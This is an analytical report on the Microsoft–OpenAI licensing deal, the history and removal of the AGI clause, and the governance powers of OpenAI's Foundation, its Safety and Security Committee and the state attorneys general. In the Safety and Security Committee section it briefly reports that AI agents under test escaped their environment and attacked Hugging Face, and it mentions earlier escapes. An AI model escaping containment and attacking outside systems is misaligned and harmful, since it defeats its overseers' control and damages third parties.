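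NDTV's *Satya Nadella Proud Of OpenAI Investment Amid Elon Musk's Lawsuit* quotes a 2023 boast by Nadella, produced by Musk's lawyers at the trial, that ended "we have the data, we have everything". The boast is weak support for a claim about weights because Nadella listed people, computing power and data, and it is too old to settle what Microsoft holds now.

Microsoft very probably runs its own copies of at least the models it sells through Azure. The companies' announcements do not establish whether it receives every new model automatically, whether it has copies of models it does not yet sell, or whether it can run any of them without OpenAI's continuing help.

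OpenAI could keep much more control if Microsoft needed its continuing help to run a model. For example, OpenAI might deliver the weights encrypted, to run only on protected hardware that needs a new key from OpenAI each day. It could then withdraw a model by stopping the keys, even though the files were on Microsoft's machines. Microsoft would have good commercial reasons to refuse, because a mistake or quarrel at OpenAI could shut down Microsoft's products overnight. Neither company mentioned any such arrangement when they announced their agreements.

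### Whether ending exclusivity helps the board

Microsoft no longer has exclusive rights, so OpenAI can sell its models through other companies' clouds. This could bring more of the models' use under OpenAI's control. In the earlier invented example, Microsoft serves 70 percent of a model's use, so the board's halt averts only 30 units of harm at a fixed cost of 40. Now suppose that customers who account for 20 percent of total use move from Microsoft to a service that OpenAI itself runs on Amazon's computers. Microsoft's share falls to 50 percent, and the halt averts 50 units of harm, which is more than it costs.

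The result changes if Amazon receives a copy of the weights and runs the service itself. OpenAI would still control only 30 percent of the use, and its board would have to persuade two companies instead of one. The April amendment allows either arrangement. It permits OpenAI to "serve" its products on any cloud, which seems to mean that OpenAI runs them, but because the licence is non-exclusive, OpenAI can also grant similar rights to others. Non-exclusivity therefore gives the board more control only if OpenAI keeps the weights to itself when it signs up new distributors.

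Microsoft now depends less on any one OpenAI model. Malik notes that it has added Anthropic's Claude models to parts of Copilot, its family of AI assistants. David Berry, an analyst whom Foley quotes, thinks the shift to several suppliers lets Microsoft choose the best models, while OpenAI must have the best to attract cloud providers. If Microsoft has a good substitute to offer, it loses less by withdrawing a dangerous OpenAI model in a safety halt, but it also has less to fear if OpenAI threatens to withhold its next one.

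The threat still has some force. Microsoft wrote in its annual report that its research and product development are "not materially dependent on any single license", but it warned investors that changes in its access to other companies' technology could make its AI products less competitive.

The April amendment probably helps the board a little with future models but hardly at all with those Microsoft already runs, because it left Microsoft's existing copies in place. Microsoft also gained from the amendment. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times. The person described that certainty as royalty-free access to a leading model, without the fear that OpenAI would trigger the AGI clause.

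### Terms that the companies have not published

Whether OpenAI can withdraw a model from Microsoft's own computers depends on the terms for suspension and termination, which neither the October announcement nor the April one includes. The companies also left out how quickly OpenAI must deliver a new model, what changes Microsoft may make to it, whether OpenAI may inspect Microsoft's systems, and whether Microsoft must delete its copies when the licence ends. They did not give the compute thresholds as numbers. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) reported that the cap on OpenAI's payments to Microsoft is also secret.

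Both companies have told investors that the partnership could end or change. In a document from early 2026, OpenAI warned of harm to its business if Microsoft "modifies or terminates" it, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI IPO Risk*. In a general passage about its acquisitions and alliances, including the one with OpenAI, Microsoft wrote that arrangements may end early or need renegotiation if they fail to anticipate changing circumstances. Companies write such warnings broadly to protect themselves from lawsuits. OpenAI's warning is about what Microsoft might do, and Microsoft's does not specify who could end an arrangement or on what grounds, so neither is evidence that OpenAI's board could stop Microsoft from using a dangerous model.

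If the contract has no safety term, ordinary contract law would not help OpenAI much. A company that grants a licence for a fixed period can usually end it early only if the other side seriously breaks its terms. Microsoft would not break them by selling a model that both companies had believed to be safe.

There are reasons to think that OpenAI has some power of suspension. Suppliers of online services commonly reserve the right to cut off access in a security emergency, and OpenAI's lawyers had earlier taken great care to put the mission first in its agreements with investors. The phrase about safety guardrails must also refer to something in the full contract. But Microsoft wanted certainty and is unlikely to have accepted a broad right for OpenAI to switch off Microsoft's products. A narrow right, limited to serious dangers and perhaps requiring outside confirmation, seems more plausible.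 OpenAI had good reason to announce even a narrow right in October 2025, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware had been examining whether its mission was safe in the new structure. It did not announce one, which is slight evidence that it had not won one.

The contract may yet become public. In June 2026 OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of its S-1, the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). The public version of an S-1 normally includes the company's most important contracts, although the company may black out terms it considers commercially sensitive.

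## The AGI clause and why it was dropped

OpenAI's first licence to Microsoft did not cover AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had attained it. Microsoft would have had no right to sell a system that the board judged to be AGI, so the board would not have had to prove that the system was dangerous or persuade Microsoft to stop selling it.

The companies changed this arrangement in 2023 and October 2025, and ended it in April 2026:

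| Version | Who declares AGI | Who verifies it | Test | What Microsoft loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The nonprofit's board | Nobody, unless Microsoft sues | The charter's definition, almost word for word | Rights to the AGI system |
| 2023 addition, as reported | The nonprofit's board | The board, by a method Microsoft approves | Ability to generate investors' maximum profits, about $100 billion | Exclusive rights |
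| October 2025 | OpenAI | An independent expert panel | Not announced | Exclusivity, research IP and a share of OpenAI's revenue |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nobody | None | Nothing |

### A licence for everything short of AGI

In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power, because building a product instead would mean changing its focus. Greg Brockman, a founder of OpenAI and now its president, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". If the contract matched his description, the board could keep a system from Microsoft either by declining to license it, whatever its abilities, or by declaring it AGI.

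Declining would have been much easier because nobody would have had to define anything, but that option seems to have disappeared as Microsoft invested more. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* cites a source who claimed by late 2024 that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. The board then had only the AGI clause to rely on.

The 2019 contract stayed secret until it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit in 2026. In it, the companies defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system" that meets the charter's standard, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. The charter uses the plural, "systems." The difference might have mattered in court, because OpenAI sells many models and tools that work together, and Microsoft could have argued that no single one outperforms people at most paid work.

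Accounts of what Microsoft stood to lose also differ. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, writes that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void. Arab News' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025) describes a narrower loss, of access to the AGI technology itself. The narrower version fits the 2019 announcement better, because a licence for pre-AGI technologies would still cover them after AGI arrived. On that reading, Microsoft could have kept selling every earlier model, and declaring AGI would not have helped the board withdraw one that turned out to be dangerous.

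### A price for AGI

When Microsoft made its much larger investment in 2023, the companies added a second definition, "Sufficient AGI". According to The Decoder, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits investors were entitled to. The AI did not need to have earned those profits already, but Microsoft had to approve the method the board used to decide.

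Those profits came to about $100 billion for OpenAI's earliest investors combined, according to a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Willison quotes. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that Microsoft's part was $92 billion, a figure from its early 2023 planning documents, which lawyers disclosed in court three years later.

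A profit test made some sense as the price of buying Microsoft out, though it sounds like an odd way to recognise intelligence. OpenAI still capped its investors' profits in 2023, so once an AI could earn enough to pay them all they were owed, Microsoft would have had the return it bargained for. In a passage that Willison quotes, the financial columnist Matt Levine joked that year that OpenAI's board might hand the investors a cheque for their capped return, say "bye" and go back to working for humanity.

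The test was a poor way to return control to a mission-bound board because profit has little to do with danger. A popular office assistant might earn $100 billion, while a system that could design a new pathogen might earn nothing. The target was also due to rise. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, described by California Insider, provided for the $92 billion to grow with inflation and by a further 20 percent a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it. Four of those 20 percent increases alone would bring it to about $191 billion. If the test followed the target, an AI that barely qualified in 2025 might have failed four years later even if it was just as capable.

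It is unclear whether the profit test replaced the 2019 definition, but it was probably an additional trigger that ended only exclusivity. The board could then still have declared AGI under the older definition without Microsoft's approval. Fortune (2025) reports that until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide whether it had achieved AGI, and that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. If the test had replaced the definition, Microsoft would have had little reason to worry, because from 2023 it could have blocked a declaration by not accepting the board's method. However, the wording that Willison quotes, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" its systems could generate the profits, suggests that the test did replace the definition.

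### The dispute of 2025

By June 2025 Microsoft was asking OpenAI to remove the clause. Some Microsoft executives had thought it "arbitrary and unenforceable" from the beginning, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Futurism, a technology news site, but the company agreed to it in 2019 because it was so far behind in AI. Microsoft also had more to lose by 2025. According to The Decoder, its contract barred it from developing its own AGI until 2030, so a successful declaration of AGI could have left it without OpenAI's best system and without permission to build a substitute.

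OpenAI's executives had meanwhile discussed declaring AGI if an AI coding agent, a program that writes software with little supervision, surpassed an advanced human programmer. Windows Central reports that Microsoft could have sued OpenAI for bad faith but feared a very long case. OpenAI's argument would have been weak under the 2019 definition, because programming is a small part of economically valuable work. Even a weak claim could have tied up Microsoft's rights for years, which helps explain why Microsoft wanted to remove the clause rather than wait to defeat such a claim in court.

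Earlier that year, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had dismissed claims of AGI and suggested a far stricter test, growth of 10 percent a year in the world economy. Futurism reports that his remarks stunned some people at OpenAI, since Sam Altman had once described him as a believer in AGI. Growth figures arrive months late and reflect how widely people use a technology as well as what it can do. A board that waited for them would have regained control only after the system had spread through most of the economy.

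OpenAI's own researchers had also made a declaration of AGI harder to defend. In June 2025 Wired reported on an unpublished OpenAI paper that divided general AI capability into five levels, and on concerns that it could complicate declaring AGI. Researchers can use such a scale to describe gradual progress, but the clause required a single point at which Microsoft's rights changed. If OpenAI had declared AGI while its own researchers placed the system halfway up their scale, Microsoft's lawyers could have used the paper as strong evidence against the declaration.

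### The expert panel

Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent panel of experts had to verify it. The companies did not announce who would choose the experts, what definition they would apply or how long they could take. In a joint statement in February 2026, which Willison records, the companies wrote that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, again without describing either. The profit test cannot have survived in its original form, because OpenAI had by then replaced its investors' capped profits with ordinary shares.

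A panel had some advantages for the board. Microsoft would have found it harder to attack the judgment of experts it had agreed to than a decision by the company that stood to gain, and the panel might have reached an answer sooner than a court. But the board no longer had the final word, and if the experts were asked only whether a system was AGI, they would have had no duty to consider whether Microsoft should have it.

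In October 2025, the companies also greatly reduced the consequences of declaring AGI. Once the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would have lost its research rights, its exclusivity and its share of OpenAI's revenue. But OpenAI announced that Microsoft's rights to models and products now included those made after AGI. The clause therefore stopped protecting the board's control over the AGI system itself six months before the companies removed it.

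A verified declaration would still have saved OpenAI a lot of money. Microsoft receives 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue from product sales, a person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times in a report carried by The Irish Times. That share comes to $2 billion for every $10 billion in sales. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI, unrelated to its mission, and Microsoft had a reason to distrust any declaration OpenAI made.

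### The bargain of April 2026

The final renegotiation began with a dispute over cloud computing. OpenAI wanted to sell products through Amazon Web Services, and Microsoft was concerned that this would break the existing contract. Altman and Nadella reportedly worked out the new terms themselves over several weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Microsoft had been considering legal action over OpenAI's $50 billion arrangement with Amazon, The Irish Times reports.

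OpenAI became free to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own sales of OpenAI's models and secured OpenAI's payments to it until 2030. The companies' joint statement, which does not mention AGI, describes those payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison inferred from that phrase that the clause no longer applied, and the Financial Times reported its removal. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that no panel remains and that OpenAI has no formal obligation to announce that it has reached AGI.

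### Why the board never declared AGI

OpenAI may never have had a system that qualified. But even a board that believed it had one might have been right not to declare it. This can be illustrated with invented units of value to the mission. Ending Microsoft's rights to an AGI system gains 100. Declaring AGI loses 30 whether or not the declaration succeeds, because Microsoft sues, investors hesitate and executives spend months on the dispute. The board should then declare only if its chance of winning is above 30 percent. With a 90 percent chance, it expects to gain 90 and lose 30, but with a 25 percent chance, it expects to gain only 25 and still lose 30.

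The charter's vague definition of AGI lowered the board's chance of winning a dispute over it. Judges or experts would have had to decide questions the charter leaves open, such as whether physical jobs count and whether a system that needs occasional human help is "highly autonomous". Reasonable people could disagree about these questions, and OpenAI's financial interest in the result would have made its answers less persuasive.

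A long lawsuit would also have made winning less valuable, because AI models become outdated quickly. If half the benefit of regaining control had disappeared by the judgment, a win would have been worth only 50, and the board would have needed a 60 percent chance of success to break even. The loss from declaring might also have been well above 30, since the company depended on its opponent for money and computers.

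Microsoft could also renegotiate the clause before it was triggered. The closer OpenAI came to AGI, the more Microsoft had to gain from changing the clause, and OpenAI kept needing Microsoft's cooperation on other matters. In October 2025, OpenAI was restructuring its business, and the companies announced Microsoft's support for the restructuring alongside the new terms on AGI. In April 2026, OpenAI wanted to sell through Amazon. No public evidence shows that Microsoft demanded changes to the clause in return for its cooperation either time, but both deals weakened the clause and gave OpenAI something it wanted.

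Even a successful declaration would not have removed files from Microsoft's computers. According to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, Microsoft engineers reportedly downloaded critical OpenAI software without following the agreed procedures. A declaration would therefore have worked best before OpenAI handed the system over, when the evidence that it was AGI was probably weakest.

### A lost exit or an unusable threat

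The removal can be read as the board losing its last way out of the licence. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a critical commentary from September 2026, presents it as part of a pattern in which OpenAI's position on AGI follows its financial interests. A stronger argument for this reading is that the clause could have become more useful with time. In the example, a board with a 25 percent chance of winning would not declare today. But if there were an even chance that OpenAI would later build a system capable enough to raise the board's chance of winning to 90 percent, declaring at that point would be worth 60, so keeping the clause would be worth 30 today. Directors who dropped it because they could not use it yet would have made a serious mistake.

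The other reading is that the board gave up a threat it could never have carried out and gained certainty in exchange. A lawsuit against its largest supplier of computing power could have badly damaged OpenAI, and the two companies could plan data centres and products more easily once their agreement no longer depended on an undefined event. But a person familiar with Microsoft's position admitted in The Irish Times that the company feared the clause, so it had some bargaining value even if OpenAI's board would never have used it. For example, a company that saw a 10 percent chance of losing $50 billion would give up as much as $5 billion to remove the risk.

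Because the clause was valuable in bargaining, what the board got for giving it up matters more than whether the board would ever have declared AGI. The gains OpenAI announced in April were mostly commercial, although winding down the transfer of research methods may also help the mission. Neither company announced a right for OpenAI to suspend a dangerous model, the term that would have best served the clause's original purpose.

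The board's serious loss of control came in October 2025, before the clause was scrapped in April 2026. By April, Microsoft already had the right to use models made after AGI, so the board lost little control over them that month. The Financial Times described the scrapped clause as one that could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology, but that fits the 2019 version. How much the board lost in October depends on how likely it would have been to win a dispute under the old terms. That chance was probably low in 2025, when OpenAI's best argument that it had reached AGI was a coding agent, but it could have risen a good deal by 2032.

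### GPT-6 Astra and the meaning of a claim

On September 3, 2026, 129 days after the companies dropped the clause, OpenAI launched a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Brockman, suggested that AGI had arrived. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Slashdot's *'Welcome to the AGI Era,' OpenAI Says As GPT-6 Astra Debuts* (2026). He said that people looking back might decide that AGI had been created "about this time", perhaps with this model. He also told reporters that he personally thought "we're there", according to Tech Trenches. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials.

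An expert panel would have had much to debate in the evidence for the claim. Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's previous model had scored 65.7 percent and taken 75 minutes. But Astra scored only 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete multi-step workflows.

Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. It scored 62.7 percent under the standard conditions that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, uses to compare models fairly. The higher score is not necessarily misleading, since a person solving a puzzle also remembers earlier moves. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the foundation said the result was not proof of AGI, because the puzzles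 are closed worlds with fixed rules.

None of these results directly measures what OpenAI's charter specifies, which is performance across most economically valuable work. OpenAI's GDPval test, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, comes closer. Tech Trenches observes that OpenAI left it out of the launch materials, but concedes that a high score would not prove AGI and that the omission does not disprove it. When Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, also announced that AGI had arrived, the AI researcher Gary Marcus complained that Huang gave "no evidence and no definitions", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Marcus thought that Astra met only one or two of the ten points in his own definition. Australian specialists also disputed OpenAI's claim, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts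 disagree* (2026).

Under the 2019 terms, the board had to make the decision, so Brockman's opinion would not have been enough. If the directors had agreed with him, Microsoft would have lost the right to sell Astra, unless it persuaded a court that scores like these fell short of the definition. Under the October 2025 terms, the same claim would have gone to the expert panel. Microsoft would have kept selling Astra during the panel's deliberations and afterwards, even if the experts agreed with OpenAI. The dispute would have been over exclusivity, research methods and 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue.

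The claim that AGI has arrived now has no known effect on Microsoft's licence. Asked about AGI, Brockman said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and called it a "mission concept or ...", according to Axios' report as cited by Tech Trenches. The claim doesn't trigger a compulsory government review either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that the American pre-release review is voluntary and that Europe has none. An executive can now say that AGI has arrived without Microsoft losing any rights or his own board gaining any power. Such statements are therefore weaker evidence than a formal declaration under the old contract, which OpenAI would have had to defend against a partner with billions of dollars at stake.

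Brockman's answer may weaken OpenAI's case that the safety guardrails promised in October 2025 still apply to models that meet the old definition of AGI. If OpenAI invoked those guardrails to limit Microsoft's sales of Astra, Microsoft could reply that OpenAI's president has said reaching AGI no longer triggers anything in the contract.

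## The board's legal powers and who can enforce them

Without the AGI clause, OpenAI's board can no longer end any of Microsoft's rights by declaring that AGI has arrived. Its remaining powers come from Delaware company law, OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation (the founding document a company files with the state) and promises OpenAI made to two attorneys general in October 2025. These powers are considerable inside OpenAI, but none of them binds Microsoft directly. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can probably still stop OpenAI from giving Microsoft a new model.

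### The parties to the agreements

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a contract between the state and the OpenAI Foundation (legally OpenAI, Inc.). California agreed not to object to the recapitalisation, and the Foundation agreed to conditions on how it would govern the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, separately obtained almost the same terms, which the Delaware Department of Justice lists in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

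OpenAI Group is not a party to the California agreement, which names only the attorney general and the Foundation. The company's obligations come from its certificate, two contracts with the Foundation and the Foundation's power to replace the company's directors. Microsoft is not a party either, and the agreement does not change the parties' rights in all other transactions. If Microsoft demanded a model that its licence covered, OpenAI could not refuse merely because of its promises to California, unless the licence allowed for them.

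| Power | Who holds it | Whom it binds | Effect on a licensee such as Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing and removing directors | The Foundation, through Class N stock | OpenAI Group | None |
| Approving charter changes and sales of the company | The Foundation | OpenAI Group | Could block a licence only if the licence counted as a sale of material assets |
| Duty to consider only the mission on safety and security | Enforceable through OpenAI Group's certificate | OpenAI Group's directors | None on the licensee's own decisions |
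| Approving safety and security decisions | The Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI Group | Can stop OpenAI delivering a model, but not the licensee running one |
| Access to models, research and staff | The Foundation | OpenAI Group | None, since it does not extend to the licensee's systems |
| 21 days' notice | The attorneys general | The Foundation | None, since granting a licence does not trigger it |

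### Choosing the directors

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through special shares called Class N stock. While it holds this stock, it alone can appoint the Group's directors, and it can remove them by a vote of its own board. Class N stock is separate from the ordinary shares that make up the Foundation's financial stake. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in their commentary, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, that the Foundation could sell that whole stake and still choose the Group's board. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 groups that campaigns over the company's nonprofit duties. The memorandum supports their point, because it ties control only to Class N stock.

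Other shareholders can remove directors, though they cannot appoint any. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by campaigners who include a former OpenAI employee, cites a term in the Group's certificate that allows removal by a two-thirds vote of shareholders. Acting without the Foundation, shareholders may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This fits the memorandum, which gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but omits "sole" when describing its power to remove them.

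Microsoft therefore has a vote on whether directors stay. The Foundation held 26 percent of the shares in October 2025. If it opposed a removal, and each share carried one vote, the other shareholders would need about nine-tenths of their combined 74 percent to reach two-thirds of the total. Employees and outside investors, with 47 percent, could not do that without Microsoft. Even a successful vote would achieve little, because the Foundation would appoint the replacements and could choose people with the same views. But if the Foundation had sold its ordinary shares, as Bracy imagines, it would have no votes to cast against a removal.

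OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval before it:

- changes its stated mission or its governance guidelines;
- issues more Class N stock, or creates most other kinds of shares that vote on directors;
- changes its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of Class N stock;
- sells the company or its material assets.

A non-exclusive licence probably does not count as a sale of assets, because OpenAI keeps the model and may license it to others. An exclusive licence comes closer, and start-ups' certificates of incorporation often treat an exclusive licence of nearly everything a company owns as a sale of the company. OpenAI and Microsoft made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive in April 2026, which therefore made it less likely that the Foundation could use this approval right against the licence.

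Dismissing the chief executive has become harder for the Group's directors. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor, testified about the Group's October 2025 bylaws as an expert witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025*, a second-hand account, two-thirds of the directors who are not employees must now agree to a dismissal. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The Group now appears to have eight such directors, so six would have to vote against Sam Altman, and any three could keep him in office. The Foundation's board could avoid this obstacle by replacing the Group directors who refused. But most of its members also sit on the Group's board, so some would have to vote to remove themselves or their colleagues.

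### Decisions that only the mission may govern

OpenAI Group's certificate requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". Delaware law leaves the management of a company to its board unless the certificate provides otherwise, so a rule in the certificate binds the directors more firmly than a policy they could change themselves. The rule also protects directors who withdraw a profitable model because it is dangerous, since a shareholder could not win a lawsuit by showing that they had ignored profits. Microsoft's directors have no such duty when they decide whether to keep selling the same model.

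The memorandum does not define safety and security issues, except that they include everything the Safety and Security Committee decides. How the directors classify a licence therefore affects what they can consider when they vote on it. Suppose a partner offers OpenAI Group an extra $20 billion for the right to retrain its models without asking. The directors may weigh the money against the risk if they treat the offer as ordinary business. If they treat it as a safety issue, they must disregard the effect on shareholders, although they could still consider whether the money would help the mission. It would be sensible to treat the price as a commercial matter and the right to suspend a dangerous model as a safety issue, but the directors have to vote on the contract as a whole.

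In its 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain regretted that the duty did not expressly cover other decisions on which profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying. In a later review, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to publish its interpretation of the phrase and rated the company "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only duty, citing safety incidents there. Those incidents are indirect evidence of a breach, because directors who thought only of the mission could still make a mistake that causes a serious accident.

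*OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which campaigners published a year after the restructuring, accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. The word did disappear from OpenAI's tax filings, but the memorandum fixes the mission at the wording in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation. The Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI, so the directors' legal duty probably still includes safety.

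The Group must also publish OpenAI's 2018 charter as the principles by which it will carry out the mission. The charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. Not For Private Gain acknowledges that this commitment does not legally bind the Group, because it is not in the certificate. Even if OpenAI honoured the commitment, Microsoft could keep selling OpenAI's existing models through 2032. The end of exclusivity would at least help OpenAI share its technology with the other project.

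### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of OpenAI Group. He may attend all of the Group's board and committee meetings, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive and anything else they are given about safety. The committee can require OpenAI to take measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.

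According to the California Attorney General's memorandum, this authority comes from a September 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board and a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the Group's safety and security actions. OpenAI has published neither document. A right of approval works as a veto, so the Group's executives still choose which models to build and when to propose a launch. Bracy therefore overstates the Foundation's power in describing it as "sole authority" over such decisions.

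The 2024 resolution, as quoted in the memorandum, covers the practices of the nonprofit "and its controlled affiliates". Microsoft is not a controlled affiliate of OpenAI, so the committee has authority over what OpenAI Group does for Microsoft but not over Microsoft itself. Handing over the weights of a powerful new model is an action by the Group and plainly relates to safety, so the committee should be able to forbid it. Microsoft might then sue for breach of contract, but it would not have the model during the case.

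Once Microsoft has the weights, the committee can do much less. Halting a release ordinarily means stopping a future launch. The committee could argue that withdrawing a model already on sale is another way to reduce a risk, but OpenAI's executives could reply that halting a release is the most drastic step the memorandum allows. Either way, the committee can instruct only OpenAI, not Microsoft.

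The committee's remit also covers development, so it can act before OpenAI has anything to release. This mattered in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The committee can veto only the decisions it hears about, and Not For Private Gain points out that outsiders do not know whether OpenAI had told the committee about earlier escapes.

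Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. This is some evidence against Robert Weissman's charge, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), that the nonprofit's control is illusory. Any judgment of how well the power works depends partly on the circumstances of those delays, but they show at least that it is more than a formality.

### Access to staff and warning of changes

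A part-time committee needs expert help to judge a new model. Under a Support and Services Agreement, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models, staff and other resources without charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. The Group cannot end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent. If the committee distrusted a safety report, it could therefore ask for OpenAI's researchers to repeat the tests.

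The memorandum requires the Group to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs. The *OpenAI Report Card* mistakenly claims that it requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly. It is up to the Foundation's directors to ask for resources, and they may not have asked for much. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the public benefit corporation "ensures safety".

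The Foundation's right of access is also limited to OpenAI's own business. The agreement gives it no right to see Microsoft's records of how customers use a model, though these may show problems that OpenAI's records do not. To see them, the Foundation would have to rely on whatever right of inspection OpenAI has under the licence.

The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a change to its mission, a serious weakening of Class N stock or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general may hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and a notice that lacks material facts does not count as filed. However, the memorandum gives the attorney general no veto when the 21 days are over, so the state would have to persuade a court to stop the change.

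Granting a licence is not on the list, so OpenAI Group could license its most capable model to ten more companies without giving this notice, provided the deals did not amount to a change of control. The attorney general might still learn of them in time, because the Group's senior executives must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The Foundation must also give notice of any material change to the Safety and Security Committee's authority, so it should not be able to weaken that committee quietly to get a licence approved.

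### Two boards with mostly the same members

In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince, two bank executives, to the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group, which already had seven directors in common. On September 9 it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the Foundation's board alone. All of the Foundation's eleven directors except Christiano and Kolter now also sit on the Group's board.

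OpenAI had promised both states a second Foundation director who does not serve on the Group's board within a year. Christiano clearly satisfies the Delaware Department of Justice's version, which requires at least two such directors. The California version is less clear, because it requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the committee's chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" meant someone already a director in October 2025, one of the seven should have left the Group's board, and none of the recent appointments changed that. If it meant a director in office at the deadline, Christiano is enough. The second reading serves the promise's evident purpose, and the *OpenAI Report Card*, which is otherwise harsh, accepts that OpenAI met the minimum. Its complaint that OpenAI acted "at the last minute" seems exaggerated, since the appointment came about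 six weeks before the deadline.

The critics' argument about loyalty is stronger. *Not For Private Gain* argues that if directors on both boards are loyal mainly to the business, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them means very little. Several directors also have business ties to the company. Vélez and Vince run companies that are OpenAI customers, and Taylor runs Sierra, which OpenAI lists as a partner. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares in Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it about two months after the restructuring. The memorandum requires a majority of the Group's directors to be independent, but the Group's board decides who counts as independent.

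These ties could make a halt less likely, because a director whose own company uses OpenAI's models has a reason to keep them available, whoever sells them. The ties do not give Microsoft control of the board, and most involve other companies.

OpenAI maintains that the Foundation controls the business and that the company's mission and commercial success "advance together" under the new structure. In its earlier *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told California's attorney general that critics had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. That letter answered a petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations and predates the final structure, so it cannot settle whether the present overlap works. The Group's certificate also forbids directors to consider profit on safety, a rule it would not need if the mission and profit always advanced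 together.

A stronger defence of the overlap is that directors who help run a business know what is happening in it. With two separate boards, the Foundation might depend on reports from the people it was supposed to supervise. But the memorandum lets Kolter stay informed as an independent director by attending the Group's meetings without joining its board. OpenAI could extend that right to Christiano and several more directors without giving any of them a duty to investors. The memorandum also requires directors on both boards to take annual training on the two sets of duties, but this does less to address the conflict.

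### What the attorneys general can do

Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state. Either can act when the Foundation's directors neglect their duties. Not For Private Gain infers that an attorney general could intervene if the Foundation's directors kept Group directors who were undermining the mission, or if the safety committee let a dangerous model go ahead for commercial reasons. This is plausible, but the attorney general would have to prove what the directors knew and why they acted. The campaigners sensibly want the committee to record its reasons at the time of each important decision, because those minutes would be better evidence than testimony years later.

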